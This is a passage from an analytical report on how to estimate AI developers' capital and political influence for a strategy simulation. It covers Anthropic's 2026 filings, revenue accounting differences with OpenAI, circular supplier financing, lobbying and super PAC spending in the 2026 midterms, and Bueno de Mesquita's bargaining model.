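| Owned or rented by its companies anywhere, end of 2025 | At most 17.2 million | 2.8 million | At most 6 to 1 (3 to 10) |
| Available for training, 2026 (IFP) | Not given | Not given | 16 to 1 |
| Made by its leading chip designer in 2026 | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |
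| Run by the government itself | At least 44,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

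## Estimating the capital of AI developers

An actor's capital depends on how long a period the simulation covers, because it includes money the actor can earn or raise along the way. A developer with $20 billion in the bank that earns $10 billion a year after costs has $30 billion for a one-year game and $70 billion for a five-year one. For a single turn, a modeller can calculate:

capital = cash at the start + revenue + new funding − running costs − payments already promised

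Each bill counts toward only one of the last two terms. Few developers publish all five numbers, so modellers usually use a single proxy instead.

### Seven proxies for capital

| Proxy | Anthropic's figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $132 billion (September 2026) | Leaves out future income and bills |
| Funds raised since founding | $141 billion (June 2026) | Includes money already spent |
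| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | Only a small part can become cash during the game |
| Revenue run rate | $65 billion (July 2026) | Leaves out costs |
| Operating cash flow | $3.9 billion (first half of 2026) | Falls when a company spends more in order to grow |
| Borrowing capacity | Credit line of about $15 billion | Depends on lenders' confidence |
| Parent company's allocation | None | The parent can change it at any time |

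Funds raised and cash in hand are unusually close for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's stock market filing, which reports $141.1 billion raised by the end of June 2026 and $131.7 billion still in hand. Anthropic had therefore spent only $9.4 billion more than it earned in five years. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at that date, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. For a developer with large losses, funds raised would overstate cash by much more.

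Valuation is the price of the whole company, but a company can sell only a small part of itself in a year. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from a separate sale to suppliers, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic received $79.4 billion from the public offering, so its own total was about $105 billion, or 7 percent of its $1.5 trillion valuation. SpaceX raised $86 billion in June, or 5 percent of its $1.77 trillion valuation, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

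These two sales suggest a rough rule that a leading developer can raise 5 to 7 percent of its valuation in a good year. For OpenAI, which Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* values at $852 billion, that would be $43 to $60 billion. The rule depends on investors' mood. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offering price, which added about $250 billion to its valuation but raised no money for the company. A month earlier, the research firm New Constructs had estimated Anthropic's worth at $150 billion.

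Borrowing adds less capital. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Blackstone, an investment company, expects rating agencies to give Anthropic a BB+, one notch below investment grade. At that rating, Anthropic would pay higher interest than a safer borrower.

### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2, 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, a net loss of $23.3 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Anthropic could look rich judged by its revenue alone, roughly break-even by its operating loss, deeply unprofitable by its net loss, or insolvent by its spending commitments.

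**Revenue** is what customers paid for Anthropic's products. It rose 47 percent in three months, from $11.6 billion to about $17 billion, even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so on this accounting no revenue was left to add to the company's cash. Revenue can also fall quickly, because five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026 and many customers can leave whenever they like, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

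**The operating loss** is closer to spending power because it accounts for the cost of running the business, but it also includes expenses that use no cash. Without one of these, a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that also excluding stock-based pay gives an adjusted margin of 15 percent, or roughly $2.5 billion. Over the first half of the year, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million but a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

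**The net loss** is almost useless for estimating spending power. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion, and the shares it is due to receive double in value to $2 billion. Accounting rules treat the notes as debt, so the company records a $1 billion loss although no money has left its accounts. The loss therefore grows as investors value the company more highly, which is also when it can raise money most easily.

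This charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic's net loss shrank from $66.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $23.3 billion in the third, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports, while its operating result got worse. A modeller who used net loss would conclude that the business had improved.

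Anthropic's commitments are mostly future payments for compute and infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* gives $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, $121 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. The total is nearly seven times Anthropic's cash, but only about $70 billion is due within twelve months. The total excludes another $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under deals without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

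A developer's compute commitments show how much compute it expects to need and how far suppliers trust it to pay. They don't show how much it can spend now, and payments due during the game reduce that amount. Some commitments are also more binding than others. For example, Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX deal early, but its Amazon contract lasts until 2036.

When a company doesn't publish its total commitments, modellers can estimate them by adding up the individual contracts in its filing. The New York Times did this for Anthropic before the company filled in its table of obligations on November 2, and reached $807 billion, within 10 percent of the later figure. The method works less well for a company that has filed nothing, because many contracts are private.

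### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic uses gross accounting, meaning it records the full price of sales through cloud partners. Before 2026, OpenAI used net accounting, recording only its 20 percent share of Microsoft's sales.

Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about half of the gross margin on these sales, meaning what remains after the cost of compute. If compute costs $40 for every $100 of sales, the two methods compare as follows:

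| | Anthropic, through a cloud partner | OpenAI, through Microsoft before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's recorded revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Developer's compute cost | $40 | $0 |
| Cloud partner's cut, recorded as an expense | $30 | $0 |
| Left for the developer | $30 | $20 |

Anthropic records five times as much revenue but keeps only one and a half times as much money.

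In an April 2026 memo to staff, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, argued that gross accounting inflated Anthropic's run rate, which had just passed $30 billion, by about $8 billion. Gizmodo points out that the remaining $22 billion would put Anthropic behind OpenAI's $24 billion rather than ahead of it.

OpenAI's figure of $8 billion looks high but possible. Payments to cloud partners were about 8 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so subtracting only those payments would take $2.4 billion off a run rate of $30 billion. OpenAI's old method would subtract much more, because it leaves out 80 percent of cloud sales. It would give a cut of $8 billion only if cloud sales were $10 billion, a third of Anthropic's run rate. Epoch AI estimates that cloud sales were only 20 to 25 percent of revenue in 2025, which would give a cut of $5 to $6 billion. OpenAI had an obvious interest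 in a high figure, but the share of cloud sales may also have grown since 2025.

The same difference later caused confusion about OpenAI's run rate. Several outlets reported in September that it was nearly $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives $50 billion. Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* attributes most of the gap to an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's by including sales through cloud partners. Business Today adds that investors applied the 70 percent growth OpenAI reported to a base of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. The two explanations are consistent if the $40 billion already included sales through cloud partners.

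If so, gross accounting makes OpenAI's revenue about 40 percent higher. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, so the two companies compare like this:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $17 billion | $10 billion | 70% |
| Gross for both | $17 billion | $14 billion | 21% |
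| Net for both | $12.5 billion | $10 billion | 25% |

The last row reduces Anthropic's revenue by the same proportion as Dresser's memo did. Anthropic has more revenue under every method, but using the same method for both companies shrinks its lead by about two thirds. A simulation can use gross revenue to represent how much customers spend on a developer's models, but gross revenue is a worse measure of capital, especially for OpenAI, which since April 2026 has received nothing from Microsoft's sales of its models.

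Run rates also depend on the dates they cover. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees. When a company is growing fast, this gives a much higher number than multiplying a recent quarter's revenue by four. Anthropic earned $4.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to $19 billion a year, but Epoch AI puts its run rate at the end of that quarter at $30 billion.

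### Developers that belong to larger companies

The capital of Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI is whatever their parent companies choose to give them, which can change much faster than an independent developer's bank balance.

The best public evidence of DeepMind's spending is the line in Alphabet's accounts that mostly covers shared AI research. It was $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $5.4 billion, an annual rate of about $22 billion. The line also includes some legal, personnel and charity costs, and may leave out research closely linked to particular products. Epoch AI estimates that the AI research portion was perhaps $15 to $20 billion a year at the end of 2025.

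A dollar also buys more compute at DeepMind, which mostly uses Google's own chips and pays no profit to an outside cloud company. Epoch AI suggests that DeepMind's costs are under $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, while OpenAI's spending implied about $1.70. $10 billion would therefore pay for at least 1.1 million H100-equivalents for a year at DeepMind and about 670,000 at OpenAI. A simulation that gives both developers the same price for compute should raise DeepMind's starting capital to reflect this difference.

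The research budget is a low estimate of what Alphabet could provide in a race. Alphabet's cash exceeded Anthropic's $132 billion in June 2026, but it also has to support the rest of the company. A simulation could start DeepMind at $22 billion a year and let Alphabet raise the budget each turn. The 60 percent increase from 2024 to 2025 would be a reasonable first limit.

Meta publishes no budget for its AI division. It earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, but it said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Its known deals to rent compute total $7 to $8 billion a year, and it spent $15 billion on a deal to hire the head of the data company Scale AI. These two figures show that Meta is willing to spend on AI, but they can't be added together to estimate its AI budget, because they leave out the chips it buys and mix yearly payments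 with a single purchase.

SpaceXAI's capital is even harder to estimate, because SpaceX also has to pay for rockets and satellites. SpaceX receives about $26 billion a year from renting chips to Anthropic and Google, which adds to its capital but reduces the compute SpaceXAI can use.

### How the ranking changes

| Developer | Cash | Latest share sale | Valuation | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Other evidence |
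|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $132 billion | $105 billion | $1.5 trillion | $17 billion | Adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion |
| OpenAI | Not published | $11 billion so far | $852 billion | $10 billion | Operating loss of $10.9 billion |
| Google DeepMind | Parent: over $132 billion | None | None of its own | Not published separately | Parent's shared research line: $22 billion a year |
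| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Not published separately | None | None of its own | Not published separately | Parent's advertising: over $200 billion a year |
| SpaceXAI | Not published separately | Parent: $86 billion | Parent: $1.77 trillion | Not published separately | Parent's chip rentals: $26 billion a year |
| DeepSeek | Not published | Not published | Not published | Perhaps $0.5 billion | None |

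The DeepSeek figure is a placeholder. It assumes, using Epoch AI's ratio, that China's six leading AI firms together earned one tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which earned $27 billion in the quarter. That gives $2.7 billion, or an average of $450 million per firm. DeepSeek may earn less than the average, because its models are free to download. ByteDance would need a much higher value, because Goldman Sachs projects that China's four big technology companies will spend an average of about $25 billion each on AI in 2026.

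OpenAI's loss comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which also gives an adjusted operating margin of −109 percent. The loss is probably an adjusted figure, since it matches 109 percent of $10 billion in revenue, or $10.9 billion. It should therefore be compared with Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion rather than its operating loss of $567 million. This widens the gap between the two companies from $10.3 billion to $13.4 billion for the quarter.

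We cannot say how long OpenAI can sustain such losses without a figure for its cash. The company raised $11 billion in the first stage of a new funding round, at a lower valuation than it had wanted, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* ("OpenAI increases its revenue by 50 percent but loses even more money"). That amount would cover about one quarter's loss.

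No developer ranks first on every proxy. SpaceXAI has the highest valuation if the modeller counts all of SpaceX, and DeepMind has the most known cash if the modeller counts all of Alphabet. Anthropic has the largest share sale, and the highest revenue of any developer that reports its own. OpenAI leads Anthropic on compute spending. It planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, while Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months and would reach $29 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third.

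The choice of measure matters even between the two independent companies. If a modeller sets Anthropic's capital at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets OpenAI's in proportion, OpenAI starts at 28 by valuation, 29 by revenue, 5 by latest share sale and 86 by compute spending. Spending shows what a company has been willing and able to pay, but it also uses up capital. A developer that spends heavily and loses money may therefore start with a high score while its cash is running low.

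### Suppliers that fund their customers

In a circular deal, a chip or cloud company invests in an AI developer, which then buys the investor's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $1 billion for a developer's shares, and the developer spends the same $1 billion on its chips. The chipmaker has its cash back and owns the shares, so the developer has in effect paid for the chips with part of the company.

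The $26 billion sale that accompanied Anthropic's stock market listing fits this pattern. According to Playtech, the buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing capacity. Anthropic's commitments linked to Broadcom and Google alone are more than ten times the $26 billion. Amazon, a major supplier to Anthropic, has also announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that Dresser told staff OpenAI's partnership with Amazon's cloud business had brought "frankly staggering" demand.

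Suppliers can also guarantee debt instead of lending cash. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic gets the use of hardware worth more than twice its own credit line, and lenders rely largely on Broadcom's promise to pay. An estimate of Anthropic's borrowing capacity based only on its credit rating would leave out this financing.

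These deals make some measures of demand and profit less reliable. A supplier can record both a sale to the developer and a gain on its stake in the developer. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Adding that gain to Amazon's starting capital would be a mistake unless Amazon can sell the shares during the game.

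Circular funding still gives developers real chips, and it is only part of their money. Suppliers provided about a quarter of the $105 billion that Anthropic raised in November, and customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in the previous quarter. Several actors can run short of money at once, which is a larger problem for a simulation. If investors lose confidence in AI, developers raise less from share sales, while their suppliers' stakes lose value and the suppliers become less willing to invest. Drawing each company's funding independently will understate this risk.

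### Counting a contract as both compute and capital

A purchase commitment gives a developer chips in exchange for future payments. A modeller can easily add the chips to the developer's compute but forget to subtract the payments from its capital. The player controlling that developer can then spend the same money again on more chips.

Anthropic's budget for the year starting October 2026 shows the size of the error. The calculation assumes revenue and ordinary costs stay at their third-quarter level. It excludes the non-cash $2 billion donation charge and subtracts compute costs only as part of the commitments.

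| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | 132 |
| Share sales in November | +105 |
| Revenue | +68 |
| Costs other than compute | −22 |
| Payments due on commitments | −70 |
| Left to spend or keep | 213 |

A modeller who adds the contracted chips without subtracting the $70 billion would estimate Anthropic's capital at $283 billion, a third too high. Counting the whole $895 billion as capital, perhaps because news reports call it investment, would give an estimate of almost $1.2 trillion. Subtracting the whole $895 billion in the first turn would bankrupt Anthropic before it could act.

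The $213 billion estimate is rough. If Anthropic keeps buying short-term compute at the third quarter's rate of $5 billion, it will have about $20 billion less. Digitec calculates that revenue will total $200 billion over the year if it instead grows by 47 percent every quarter. That would add about $130 billion to the estimate, before subtracting the cost of any extra compute.

The rules also need to match each payment with the chips it pays for. Contracted chips should count toward a developer's compute once they start running, and each turn's payment should be subtracted from the developer's capital. The supplier's capital should rise by that payment minus the supplier's costs. If the developer cancels a contract or stops paying, the chips should return to the supplier, and the remaining payments should be removed unless the contract still requires them.

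## Estimating the political influence of AI developers

A developer's political influence depends on who is making the decision and what is being decided. A company may have a lot of influence on one government agency and none on another, or get the export rule it wants while failing to stop a safety law. Modellers therefore can't settle a disagreement about influence by counting, as they could in principle with a developer's chips.

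*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) treats influence as a causal link between an actor's preferences and the final decision, so a researcher needs to know what would have happened without the actor. If a developer spends $10 million opposing a licensing rule that Congress was going to reject anyway, the developer gets the result it wanted without having influenced it.

Groups can influence governments by lobbying officials, campaigning to change public opinion or helping choose who holds office. They may also have structural power, which means that governments give way because they need business investment. This power could be large in AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. A government that wants such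 investment may avoid upsetting developers even without being lobbied.

Rival groups can cancel each other out, so a policy may stay the same despite large efforts on both sides. A group that shaped a bill before its publication also has little reason to lobby afterwards, so an observer who starts watching then may conclude that the group had no influence.

### Four ways to measure influence

The easiest way to estimate influence is to count resources, such as lobbying budgets or staff. Dür describes an American project that tested this method on 98 policy issues that randomly selected lobbyists had worked on most recently. A group's financial resources were a weak predictor of its success, and business groups did only slightly better than others. Low spending can also be a sign of influence. The European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform of agricultural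 policy, so the lobbies may not need to do much.

A researcher can instead ask insiders who has influence, usually in a survey. This method can cover every channel of influence at once, including private conversations that leave no record. But it measures reputation, and the people answering have reasons to mislead. A lobbyist may exaggerate their group's influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that business had far more influence than they did, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Outside experts have less at stake, but may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

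Process-tracing follows a single decision from what a group wanted, through its meetings with officials, to the final text. A careful study can rule out other explanations, but it takes so much evidence that researchers can cover only a few cases. It also tends to underestimate influence, because secret meetings leave gaps in the evidence. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In one case, an oil companies' forum strongly opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and prevented it. The researcher still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential.

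The last method compares outcomes with what each group wanted. One version places all positions on a scale and calculates how far the government moved toward the group:

influence = |group's ideal − government's first position| − |group's ideal − final position|

Suppose 0 means no new AI rules and 100 means very strict ones. A developer wants 20, and the government starts at 70 and ends at 50. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30, so the developer's estimated influence is 20 points. This method works even when all the lobbying is secret, and researchers can apply it to many decisions. But it tends to overestimate influence, because the government may have moved for other reasons, such as public opinion. It can also miss influence completely. If the developer had helped elect officials who already wanted 20, the government would have started at 20 and the estimate would be zero.

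Measured lobbying success also depends on the policy used for comparison. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) finds that assessments of success change when researchers account for the reversion point, the policy that applies if no decision is made. Suppose the developer wants a policy at 20, and state laws equivalent to 80 would apply without a federal law. A federal law at 50 is 30 points from the developer's preferred policy, but 30 points closer to it than the state laws.

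A related method compares actors in pairs (six pairs for four developers) and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the outcome. Actors with extreme positions score badly even if they moved the outcome a long way. Dür thinks this may be why the United States scored well below the European Union and Japan, and only slightly above the oil-exporting countries, in an example based on the 1992 climate convention.

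Dür recommends combining methods because process-tracing tends to give low estimates of influence and comparing outcomes tends to give high ones. Designers of a simulation could trace two or three decisions in detail and use the results to check a cruder score for every developer.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

A group that loses on 80 percent of issues may still be influential if it wins on the 20 percent it cares about. The American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built this idea into a forecasting model that he began developing in the 1980s. For each issue, an actor has a position, a capability (the resources it could use) and a salience (how much it cares about this issue compared with others). Its weight in the bargaining is:

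weight = capability × salience

Here is an invented example about how strict an AI law should be:

| Actor | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 70 | 30% | 21 |
| Undecided senators | 50 | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Safety group | 90 | 30 | 90% | 27 |

The first forecast is the position that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote if each actor used its weight to support the option closer to its own position. Here that is 50, the senators' position. It beats 20 by 42 to 21 because the safety group prefers it, and it beats 90 by 36 to 27 because the developer prefers it.

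Using capability alone would give a different answer, because the developer has 70 of the 130 points and could outvote the other two to get 20. It could also get 20 if its salience rose from 30 to 80 percent, which would give it a weight of 56 out of a total of 98.

The actors then bargain. Each one considers whether to press another to change its position, and estimates its chance of success from the support that each side would attract. An actor's support is its weight multiplied by how much closer one position is than the other. If the senators press the developer to move from 20 to 50, the safety group backs them, since 50 is 30 points closer to its own position:

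- Support for the senators: (15 + 27) × 30 = 1,260
- Support for the developer: 21 × 30 = 630

The senators' chance of winning is two in three. The developer's low salience makes it an even more tempting target, because an actor that cares little about the issue may concede without resisting. Actors that expect to lose shift their positions, and the model repeats the process until no actor expects to gain from another challenge.

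This model predicts an outcome from estimates of influence, but it doesn't produce those estimates. Bueno de Mesquita usually got them from interviews with experts, so they have the same faults as other insider judgements. Salience is especially hard to quantify. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll shortly before the 2026 US midterms in which less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, and another in which 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem. But Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

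Much of the difference arises because the first two polls made people choose a single issue, while the exit poll let them name several. All of these percentages count people, whereas the model's input should measure how much each person cares. A modeller who used them anyway would give the public about 19 times as much weight with the 56 percent figure as with the 3 percent figure.

### Lobbying, contracts, users and downloads

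Most modellers need a quicker method than interviews. The proxies below are public, but they measure very different things, and several of the figures are one or two years old.

| Proxy | Figures | What it measures best |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying disclosures | Meta about $24 million, OpenAI $1.8 million, Anthropic $0.7 million (2024) | Effort to persuade federal officials |
| Campaign spending | At least $54 million by the main industry network, $63 million by its main rival (2026 midterms) | Effort to choose lawmakers or warn them |
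| Government contracts | Up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (July 2025) | How much a government uses a developer's products |
| Users | ChatGPT 800 million a week, Google's Gemini app 650 million a month (October 2025) | Reach among the public |
| Downloads of open models | Chinese developers about 17 percent, American developers about 16 percent (year to August 2025) | Interest among programmers |

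**Lobbying disclosures.** US law requires lobbyists to register and report what they spend. The reports leave out campaign donations and most advertising. They list the issues a company lobbied on but don't divide the money between them, so Meta's total includes spending on subjects such as privacy and competition law that have little to do with AI models. If a simulation set influence by these totals, Meta would start with 34 times as much as Anthropic.

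Measuring influence by the value of government contracts would rank the four developers with Pentagon contracts equally, because their contracts had the same maximum value. But the Pentagon did not treat them equally. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, it designated the company a supply chain risk in early 2026. Segal notes that the US military was using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran at the time. Contracts can give a developer bargaining power if the government depends on its products, but that dependence did not prevent Anthropic's designation.

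**Users.** Ghiberdic and Zoe L's simulation sets starting influence from monthly users and data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models that anyone can download. User numbers suit the simulation's income rule, where influence represents demand. They are a poor guide to lobbying, because a user count doesn't show how many users would write to their representatives if the developer asked.

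Companies also count users over different periods. Google reports monthly users and OpenAI reports weekly users, so a person who opens a chatbot once a month counts toward Google's figure but usually not toward OpenAI's. ChatGPT must have at least as many users in a month as in a week, so in October 2025 it had at least 23 percent more monthly users than Gemini, and perhaps far more. Counts of chatbot users also understate Anthropic's influence, because it sells mainly to businesses.

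The download shares in the table come from researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. A download count records requests for a model's files, which may come from automated systems. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one download, while a test program that fetches the same model every day adds 365 a year. Anthropic scores close to zero because it doesn't release its leading models for download, while DeepSeek scores highly. A modeller who combines users and downloads has to choose how much weight to give each, and that choice may determine whether DeepSeek starts the simulation with more influence than Anthropic.

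### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry spent money on the 2026 congressional elections mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. The network's main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

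Estimates of AI groups' election spending vary with what is counted. The figures up to October 20 come from CNBC's analysis of federal filings, as summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The totals for the whole campaign come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Spending | Leading the Future | Groups that want stricter rules |
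|---|---|---|
| Primaries, to October 20 | $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election, to October 20 | $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Both, to October 20 | $34 million | $39 million |
| Whole campaign | At least $54 million | $63 million (Public First alone) |

The totals in the last row are about 60 percent higher, probably because they include late spending and payments that the filings analysis left out. The ratio between the two sides hardly changes, since supporters of stricter rules spent 15 percent more than the other side by the first count and 17 percent more by the second. A modeller who needs only the ratio can therefore use either count.

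This money is harder to attribute to particular developers. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. But Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Brockman's donations were also personal. Crediting Anthropic with $63 million and OpenAI with $54 million would count many donors' spending as that of two companies.

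It would also leave out other developers. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta was funding super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta were both backing another group.

### Did the spending work?

Leading the Future had a better record than Public First if a modeller counts only winners. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, or 85 percent, with two races still undecided. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 won, or 59 percent. Yet Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the newsletter Transformer, judged that industry groups had failed and safety groups had "won big".

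This is because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* had described this strategy in March. The network's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, who won his Texas primary without a run-off, while Public First put its money into closer contests. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance. On average, about 41 of the 48 will win even if the group's money has no effect.

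Public First's record is no clearer. If each of its 17 candidates had an even chance without its help, and the races were independent, at least 10 would win about 31 percent of the time.

The industry did worse in close races. Groups connected with Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost. Hashim describes this as the network's only competitive race, but UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network also spent more than $500,000 supporting Republicans who lost in Montana and North Carolina. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided. That count is weaker evidence about AI money, because the cryptocurrency industry spent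 far more than the AI groups did.

A simpler explanation for most of these losses is that Republicans did badly almost everywhere. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Republican-aligned Senate Leadership Fund spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, which suggests that their party mattered more than their position on AI.

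Contests in which party and AI policy did not align are more informative. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in the primaries, while a group favoring stricter rules supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as the national swing would predict. In California, the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against a sitting Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. A swing toward Democrats can't easily explain Gomez's defeat, so it is better evidence that spending by AI safety groups had an effect, though many other things could have caused it.

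The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35. NDTV Profit suggests that this may have been the industry network's highest-profile achievement. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin argues instead that Leading the Future did not celebrate because it knew it wasn't responsible. The lack of celebration is weak evidence, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, which supports Calvin's doubts about how much the industry gained.

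The spending may even have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was far behind the leading candidates when Leading the Future made him its first target, and that the attention boosted his campaign. But in Ghiberdic and Zoe L's simulation, a developer that chooses to build influence always gains some. A more realistic rule would let the attempt fail or create new opponents.

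Election results are also weak evidence of whether voters accepted the networks' views on AI, because many advertisements were about other subjects. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, while one supporting Gober called him a "MAGA warrior".

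Critics of Leading the Future say it wanted to frighten lawmakers away from regulating AI as well as win seats. If that worked, the effect would be bills that nobody introduced, which vote counts would not show. Hashim expects lawmakers to fear the industry's money less after the midterms and predicts a strong AI law in early 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, because the president can veto a bill and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

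One election can show that tens of millions of dollars did not reliably overcome a strong national swing, but not how many votes or how much influence a million dollars buys. Because the same swing affected every race, 12 close contests provide much less information than 12 independent ones would. A better test would compare similar races with and without AI money over several elections and check how the winners voted on AI bills. Until someone does this, a modeller could try a range of effects for campaign spending, including zero.

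### Anthropic's leaked bill

One example of influence on a single issue is the draft AI law that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft did not require evaluators of AI models to hold a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

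Anthropic had recently given $40 million to an organisation that campaigns for stronger safeguards, yet people who shared that aim attacked Anthropic's proposal. Although they had far less money than the company, they got it to promise a change. The proxies for influence would not have helped predict this. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, the critics' salience probably made up for some of what they lacked in capability.

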